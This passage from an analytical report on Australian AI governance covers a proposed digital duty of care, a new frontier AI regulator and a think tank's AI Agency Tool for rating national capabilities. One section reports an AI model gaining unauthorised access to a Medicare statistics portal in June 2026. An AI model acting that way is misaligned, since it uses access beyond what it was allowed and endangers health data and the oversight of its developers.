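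The Attorney-General's Department named the communications minister, the attorney-general and the employment minister as the lead ministers for the first three, respectively. Several ministers therefore still shared the work of writing AI rules, even with the new office.

The digital duty of care is the most developed of the five. It would require online services to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, instead of waiting for complaints about particular posts. It was a key recommendation of the review of the Online Safety Act, to which the centre had made a submission, and the government consulted on it between late 2025 and early 2026. *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia*, an issues paper published by the Department of Infrastructure in May 2026, proposes applying the duty to every service the Act already covers. The eSafety Commissioner would look for failures in a company's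 systems and not usually investigate single pieces of content.

The duty would matter most for AI that people use directly online. The operator of a companion chatbot, for example, might have to test whether it encourages self-harm and fix the problem before a user is hurt. Software that an employer uses privately to rank job applicants would probably fall outside the duty, although it was a central example of high-risk AI in 2024. The duty leaves companies to decide which steps are reasonable, at least until the regulator challenges them. That makes the law more adaptable than ten fixed guardrails but gives companies less certainty about what they must do.

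The centre's submission shows that it took part in the review, along with at least 147 others, but not that it proposed the duty or that the reviewer relied on its submission. Searches have found no statement by the Tech Policy Design Institute on how the duty should apply to AI.

### The Medicare breach and the new regulator

In June 2026 an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. After OpenAI reported this, the government commissioned a rapid review in September, and on 10 November it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that one was to consider making AI companies report cyber incidents and "misaligned" behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended. Another was to consider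 criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules.

On the same day, Albanese announced mandatory safety and security standards for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia, and a new regulator that could impose significant penalties. Companies would have to let independent evaluators examine their models, keep security controls in place throughout development and use, and notify the government quickly of incidents. White reported in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that they would also have to assess risks and disclose their safety and security frameworks.

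Several of these duties resemble the 2024 guardrails, especially those on testing, security and outside assessment. But the duties depend on who built the model, whereas most of the guardrails depended on how someone used it. A bank that uses a simple program to refuse loans would probably have come under the guardrails but is unlikely to come under the new standards.

None of the three alternatives to the centre's approach has been fully adopted. Per Capita's side gained a dedicated regulator but not an economy-wide AI Act. The government has now addressed Gradient's 2023 warning about frontier models. The Productivity Commission's supporters can point out that the government acted on a specific gap after finding it. Their critics can reply that this shows the weakness of waiting, because the government found the gap only when a model entered a government system.

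The centre neither predicted nor opposed this outcome in its reports, and searches have found no statement by the Tech Policy Design Institute for or against the new regulator. Albanese said the task was to "shape AI rather than AI shape us". Five months earlier, the institute had used similar language when it invited countries to shape a technology "already shaping our world", but the phrase is too common to count as evidence of influence.

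Parliament was running its own inquiry at the time through the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which both houses had appointed on 20 August with a report due by the end of November. In October the committee sent the government a letter with early recommendations. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported an accusation that the government had vetted the letter first. A senator was concerned about interference. If the accusation is right, agreement between the committee and the government is weaker evidence that outside witnesses persuaded either of them. Searches have found no testimony by the institute to this committee.

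The committee's final report in November contained more than 40 recommendations. According to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, the committee supported the AI safety regulator and noted that Albanese had already announced it. It also wanted companies to pay creators whose work they use for training, employers to consult staff before introducing AI, and a new parliamentary committee to monitor the technology.

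The new frontier AI regulator will make it harder to avoid the centre's old question of how agencies should share responsibility for AI. If an AI agent steals patients' records, the new regulator, the privacy regulator and the cyber security agencies could all have a claim to lead the response, with the AI Safety Institute advising them. The government has not yet explained how they would divide the work.

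As of early December 2026, Australia still has no AI Act, and the 2024 guardrails remain abandoned. The government has announced the frontier safeguards and the regulator, but parliament has not passed legislation for them. The bill for the national standards is due in early 2027, and the government has the committee's recommendations. The digital duty of care may be further along. In November, iTnews reported Google's warning that a new internet safety bill could cut under-18s off from Gmail, but it is unclear whether that bill contains the duty.

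## Measuring Australia's AI capabilities, 2025 to 2026

While the government was changing its mind about AI rules, the Tech Policy Design Institute was working mainly on how much say Australia has over the AI it depends on. Politicians and companies usually call this "AI sovereignty", but they mean different things by it. According to *Key issues and committee view*, a chapter of an Australian parliamentary committee report, some submitters used "sovereign capability" simply to mean Australian-owned or Australian-based. AUCloud, an Australian cloud company, defined it as the ability to get results independently of other nations while controlling the resources involved. An Australian firm that resells an American chatbot would meet only the first definition.

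The institute's main complaint was that people treat sovereignty as all or nothing, a standard nearly every country fails. When a hospital uses AI to read scans, for example, the patient records are Australian and the servers may be in Sydney, but an American company may own both the servers and the model, and the chips probably came from Taiwan. Calling the system "not sovereign" does not help the hospital or the government identify which of these dependencies is dangerous or which they could do something about.

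### A new deal for technology

Weaver and Hawkins had begun to develop an alternative in "System update", a 2025 essay in Australian Foreign Affairs' *Tech Wars* issue that called for an Australian-led new deal for technology. They proposed an Interoperable Tech Regulation Initiative, a coalition of countries that would back one another's right to regulate technology within their own borders. In *Building a multilateral coalition for global tech regulation*, Weaver told Riley that a country regulating American technology companies alone is exposed to economic pressure from Washington. If the other members stood with it, their combined markets would make that pressure more costly to apply.

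Weaver thought Australia could lead such a group because it had already regulated online safety, investigated digital platforms and spent years negotiating on technology at the UN. Per Capita's *Digital New Deal with Johanna Weaver* (2025) introduced the essay as a search for a future that neither the United States nor China controls.

This would be difficult because members would have to accept losses in a dispute that was not their own. A country that exports heavily to the United States might sympathise with Australia's rules for social media and still stay out of the dispute. Weaver said only that members would stand together "in principle". But the institute kept the essay's assumption in its later work that a country's power comes largely from what others need from it and much less from self-sufficiency.

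### From 101 capabilities to 103

The institute published a discussion paper in November 2025 with a draft of its AI Agency Tool, which covered 101 capabilities. According to ACS's *From AI Sovereignty to AI Agency* (2025), the draft had five parts: a list of capabilities, a stocktake of Australia's position in each, an "agency spectrum", a power score and an opportunity score. ACS, one of the institute's funders, helped pay for the project and contributed expert reviewers.

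Comments were open until 15 December. The Tech Policy Design Institute asked whether any capabilities were missing, whether it had rated any too high or too low, and whether it had judged their global scarcity correctly. Its survey, *Have Your Say*, took comments on one capability area at a time. This made it easier to draw on specialists, but a specialist in medical data, for example, didn't have to consider whether it mattered more than computing power.

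The final report, *Expanding AI Sovereignty to AI Agency*, came out in June 2026. Hawkins was the lead author, and her co-authors included Hodgman and Vili Lehdonvirta. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute had worked on the project, according to the institute's description of *From AI Sovereignty to AI Agency*, a talk about the draft.

The final list had grown to 103 capabilities, and a single agency score replaced the power and opportunity scores. The Tech Policy Design Institute also softened its position on sovereignty. In the draft it had proposed replacing the concept with AI agency, but in the final version it wrote that sovereignty was "an enduring principle" and that agency was a practical way to pursue it. It also renamed the "agency spectrum" the "sovereignty spectrum". This probably made the idea easier to accept for ministers who had promised sovereignty, but it also makes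 the difference between the two terms less clear.

### How the tool works

The capabilities fall into six layers: infrastructure and resources, data, models and applications, innovation and adoption, skills, and governance. Minerals and data centres belong to the first layer, for example, and medical records to the second. For each capability, an assessor goes through four steps:

1. Rate its maturity, meaning how far the country has developed it.
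2. Rate the country's sovereignty over it by considering four elements. *Control* is the traditional test of whether the country governs the capability itself. *Access* covers partnerships with other countries, *choice* covers resilience if a supplier fails or withdraws, and *leverage* covers competitive advantage.
3. Judge how scarce the capability is around the world.
4. Combine the maturity rating, the sovereignty rating and the scarcity judgement into an AI agency score, which then informs a recommended action.

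The institute rated Australia's agency in critical minerals as very high, which fits the steps in its assessment. Australia has a large, established mining industry, and the deposits are under Australian law, so maturity and control are strong. Choice is weaker, because China refines most of the world's rare earths and an Australian mine may have few other customers. But manufacturers need the minerals and few countries can supply them, which gives Australia leverage.

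By contrast, the institute concluded that Australia's competitive advantage in manufacturing AI chips is low. Australia has no factory that makes advanced chips, so it has little maturity or control. It has some access because it can buy chips from abroad, but there are few suppliers and it has nothing to sell in that market. The chips are very scarce, which benefits the countries that make them.

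The institute first defines AI agency as a country's power to shape its AI future, but in the last step it describes the agency score as a measure of national competitive advantage, which is slightly different. A regulator that can force a company to fix a dangerous chatbot gives Australians power over AI, whether or not it gives Australia an advantage over Canada. A country could also sell large amounts of lithium and have no influence over how AI systems treat its citizens.

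Several other institutes have reached similar views about sovereignty. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) treats it as a range of strategies for making independent decisions about AI, and recommends managed interdependence rather than a choice between autonomy and dependence. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* describes it as the ability to act strategically, "with agency and choice". Chatham House concluded that not even the United States and China can be fully self-sufficient in AI, but that middle powers can gain some control and leverage. The Australian institute mostly added measurement. Brookings offers governments a general approach, while the AI Agency Tool is meant to identify specific priorities, such as geospatial data over chip factories.

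### Eight strengths and some gaps

The institute consulted more than 250 experts from government, industry, research and civil society for its assessment of Australia. It found that most of the country's AI capabilities were still "emerging", a fairly early stage of maturity, but that its agency was much stronger. Salivio (2026), in *Australia has high AI agency in eight capabilities*, listed the capabilities with very high agency:

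- critical and other strategic minerals
- building computer vision models, which interpret images
- influence over international norms
- five kinds of data: medical, demographic, geospatial, infrastructure, and environmental and resources data.

Another 58 capabilities had high agency and only two had low agency. Most of the other 35 presumably fell in the middle, although the draft had also identified several areas with little or no evidence.

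The main gaps were computing power for the public sector and public-interest work, inclusive and discerning adoption of AI, models that reflect Australia's cultures, and regulatory oversight. Hawkins said the results showed Australia was in a better position than Australians give themselves credit for.

Australia scored very high on influencing international norms, one of its greatest strengths, but the institute wanted the government to give priority to regulatory oversight at home, one of the country's main gaps. ACS reported similar preliminary findings in November 2025. It said that model safety and alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended, was "emerging", and that capability in assurance, risk management and regulation varied.

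The gap in oversight fits the Tech Policy Design Centre's earlier call for stronger regulators. It also casts some doubt on the rating for influence. Weaver's case to Riley for Australian leadership relied partly on what Australia had done at home, such as its online safety rules, and a country that oversees AI weakly will find it harder to persuade others to copy it. Influence is also harder to measure than mineral reserves, and Weaver's career as a negotiator gave her both expertise in the subject and a reason to rate influence highly.

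### Comparing the results with the National AI Plan

The institute next compared its ratings with the commitments in the government's National AI Plan. Its main conclusion was that every significant commitment matched the evidence about where Australia should build, use or maintain an advantage, according to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *Research reveals Australia's AI advantages are overlooked*. The institute praised the plan's support for data centres, public cloud services, general AI applications, adoption by government and small businesses, and international engagement.

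This is a weak test of the plan because the institute rated 66 of the 103 capabilities (64 per cent) high or very high and only two low. A government that chose its priorities at random would have matched the evidence most of the time. The eight strongest capabilities are a more informative test, and the plan did much worse on them. Only geospatial data and international influence had significant commitments. The institute wanted more investment or better coordination for the other six.

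The Tech Policy Design Institute also concluded that the plan's "strategic silences" tended to fall in areas where Australia has low agency. Its examples were making AI chips and building frontier models, which it considered reasonable omissions for a country of Australia's size. The principle is sound, because a plan that promised money for all 103 capabilities would set no priorities. But if only two capabilities have low agency, most of the silences must be in other areas. The finding makes sense only if "low" includes many of the middling ratings, and even then the plan's silence on critical minerals and medical data doesn't fit the pattern.

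The institute's funders include the industry department, which published the plan, and Microsoft and Amazon, which sell public cloud services. A reader could therefore question both the institute's favourable verdict on the plan and its description of public cloud as a strength. But the institute also criticised the plan for neglecting six of Australia's best capabilities and asked for stronger regulatory oversight, which some of its funders may not have welcomed.

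The institute can take only limited credit for the plan, because the government published it about two weeks after the draft tool and before the consultation closed. Officials may have seen the draft findings, but the final assessment came six months after the plan, too late to inform it. MLex's *Government-backed tech think tank's new consultation to map Australia's AI capabilities* described the institute as government-backed, which is true of its funding but does not mean the government adopted its method. The institute designed the tool for any country, and the University of Oxford's *From AI Sovereignty to AI Agency* called Australia the first detailed case study. It is unclear whether any government has since used the tool to make a decision.

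### How reliable are the ratings?

The institute promotes the tool as "grounded in data rather than instinct or spin". That description suits some of the capabilities, since an analyst can count data centres or compare mineral reserves. Others require judgement, such as how inclusive a country's adoption of AI is, or how much leverage it gets from its demographic data. Consulting 250 experts makes it less likely that the institute missed an important fact. It does less to correct a bias the experts share, and people who know a field well often think it deserves more attention and money.

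The totals also depend heavily on how the institute divided the field. Five of the eight top capabilities are types of data. If the list had treated data as a single capability, Australia would have had four great strengths (minerals, data, computer vision and international influence) instead of eight. Splitting data is still useful for planning, because different departments hold medical and geospatial data, and the two raise different problems. The individual ratings are therefore more useful than the headline counts.

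Weighting causes a similar problem. The sovereignty rating already includes leverage, which depends partly on how scarce a capability is, and assessors then consider scarcity again, so scarce resources such as minerals may benefit twice. The way an assessor combines access with control matters even more. Australians have had good access to American models for years but almost no control over them. Australia therefore looks moderately secure if an assessor averages the two, but badly exposed if the weaker one sets the rating.

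The ratings also lack an international comparison. Canada has minerals, public health records and a strong community of AI researchers. If an assessor applied the same tool there and found high agency in 75 capabilities, Australia's 66 would no longer look like a hidden advantage. The score is supposed to measure competitive advantage, so assessing a few competitors would probably improve it more than adding more capabilities.

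The assessment describes Australia in 2025. Since then, the government has set up the AI Safety Institute and announced a regulator for frontier AI companies, both of which are relevant to the gaps in safety and oversight. The governance ratings therefore most need updating, while those for minerals and geospatial data should stay accurate for much longer. The assessment tool is intended to be repeatable.

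### Trading minerals for models

Australia's access faced its first real test in June 2026, the same month as the report, when the US government restricted two of the most advanced AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and users briefly lost access to them. Spatial Source's *Geospatial features strongly in Australian AI report* (2026) mentioned the ban on foreign use in its opening lines, before turning to the institute's more positive findings. The institute responded with a podcast episode on what its tool could add to the debate about dependence.

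Raff Ciccone, the government senator who chairs parliament's intelligence and security committee, drew a different lesson from the episode. In *Australia must jump into the AI capability arms race*, he argued that Australia had to be "in the tent" if Washington restricted frontier AI. He relied on trust between allies, particularly in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, and on recent reforms to defence export controls.

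Hawkins suggested that Australia bargain with its critical minerals to secure a supply of advanced chips, as the prime minister had used the country's gas to secure diesel. Merchant (2026), in *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, applied similar reasoning to AI models. She warned that Australia had not faced up to its structural dependence on the United States, since only American and Chinese companies develop frontier AI. Researchers at Stanford also expect countries to seek this kind of bargaining power. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* names critical minerals and cheap energy for data centres as possible ways to deter another country from cutting off access.

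The comparison with gas is helpful but too optimistic. Gas and diesel are both commodities, and a buyer that loses its supply of either feels the effects within weeks. A chip maker can often use stockpiled minerals for a while, and Australian miners would lose income as soon as the government held back exports. The minerals may also go to a refinery in one country and a factory in another before they reach the American company whose product Australia wants. Australia would need to sign an agreement covering several governments and firms before a crisis.

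Data is even harder to bargain with. Once a company has trained a model on a set of medical records, Australia cannot take back what the model has learned, so it loses most of its leverage with the first sale. Patients may also object. Australia could keep more control by letting companies use the records only inside a secure Australian system and charging for each project, but companies might then decide the data isn't worth the trouble.

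Computing power and energy look more promising, because a data centre needs electricity every day. Hawkins wanted Australia to use its potential as a regional data centre hub to help pay for clean energy. By September the government was going further, with the country's cyber chief pressing Anthropic and OpenAI to train their models in Australia, according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* (2026). Hosting the training would give Australia something to withhold, although the companies would still own the finished models and the US government could still restrict them.

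### The case for building at home

Critics of this strategy think Australia should own more of the technology. In October 2026 a Senate committee heard from local technology companies and AI experts who wanted the country to build AI capability from the ground up. Hendry (2026) reported in *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra* that they objected to relying solely on American companies training their models in Australia. They wanted the government to buy from local firms in the national interest, even if that meant bypassing free trade agreements.

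Their strongest point is that Australia can lose access to models that others control, as the June restrictions had just shown. If Australia never builds its own models, it will also train few engineers who know how to make one, and it will have less to fall back on in the next dispute. Greg Austin and Glenn Withers of the Social Cyber Institute (2026) had argued in March that AI was a strategic capability and that grants and gentle encouragement were no longer enough. In its *Submission to the inquiry into artificial intelligence and data centres* (2026), the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE) asked the government to make sovereign AI capability a national priority.

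In ChannelNews' *Is The New National AI Plan Right For Australia?*, the AI expert Sue Keay said the National AI Plan contained no new investment, while South Korea had pledged the equivalent of A$112 billion. She expected Australia to get good data centres but most of the returns to go to foreign investors.

Keay's comparison also shows how expensive building a frontier model could be. If Australia spent a fraction of that sum, the model might be out of date by the time it was finished, and Australian businesses would keep using American ones. The local companies that gave evidence would also gain directly from the purchasing rules they proposed. Bypassing trade agreements would invite the kind of economic retaliation that Weaver and Hawkins had designed their coalition to resist.

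The two sides disagree less than the word "sovereignty" suggests. The institute listed public computing power and culturally inclusive models among the main gaps, and filling both would involve building things in Australia rather than importing everything. The idea of concentrating on strengths was already around a year before the institute's draft. In November 2024, a Senate committee recommended in the Parliament of Australia's *Final report* that the government increase its support for sovereign AI in areas where Australia already had a comparative advantage.

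The remaining disagreement is mainly about frontier models. The opposition's industry spokesman, Andrew Hastie, has pushed for Australian-built models and compared them to nuclear weapons, which a country must either own or share through a close ally. Capital Brief (2026) reported that Ciccone preferred a "hybrid model", in which American companies train their systems on Australian data now while Australia educates the people who could build its own later. This would suit the institute's approach, provided the government funds the education. That part is easier to postpone because a generation of engineers takes ten years or more to train, while data centres bring in investment almost immediately.
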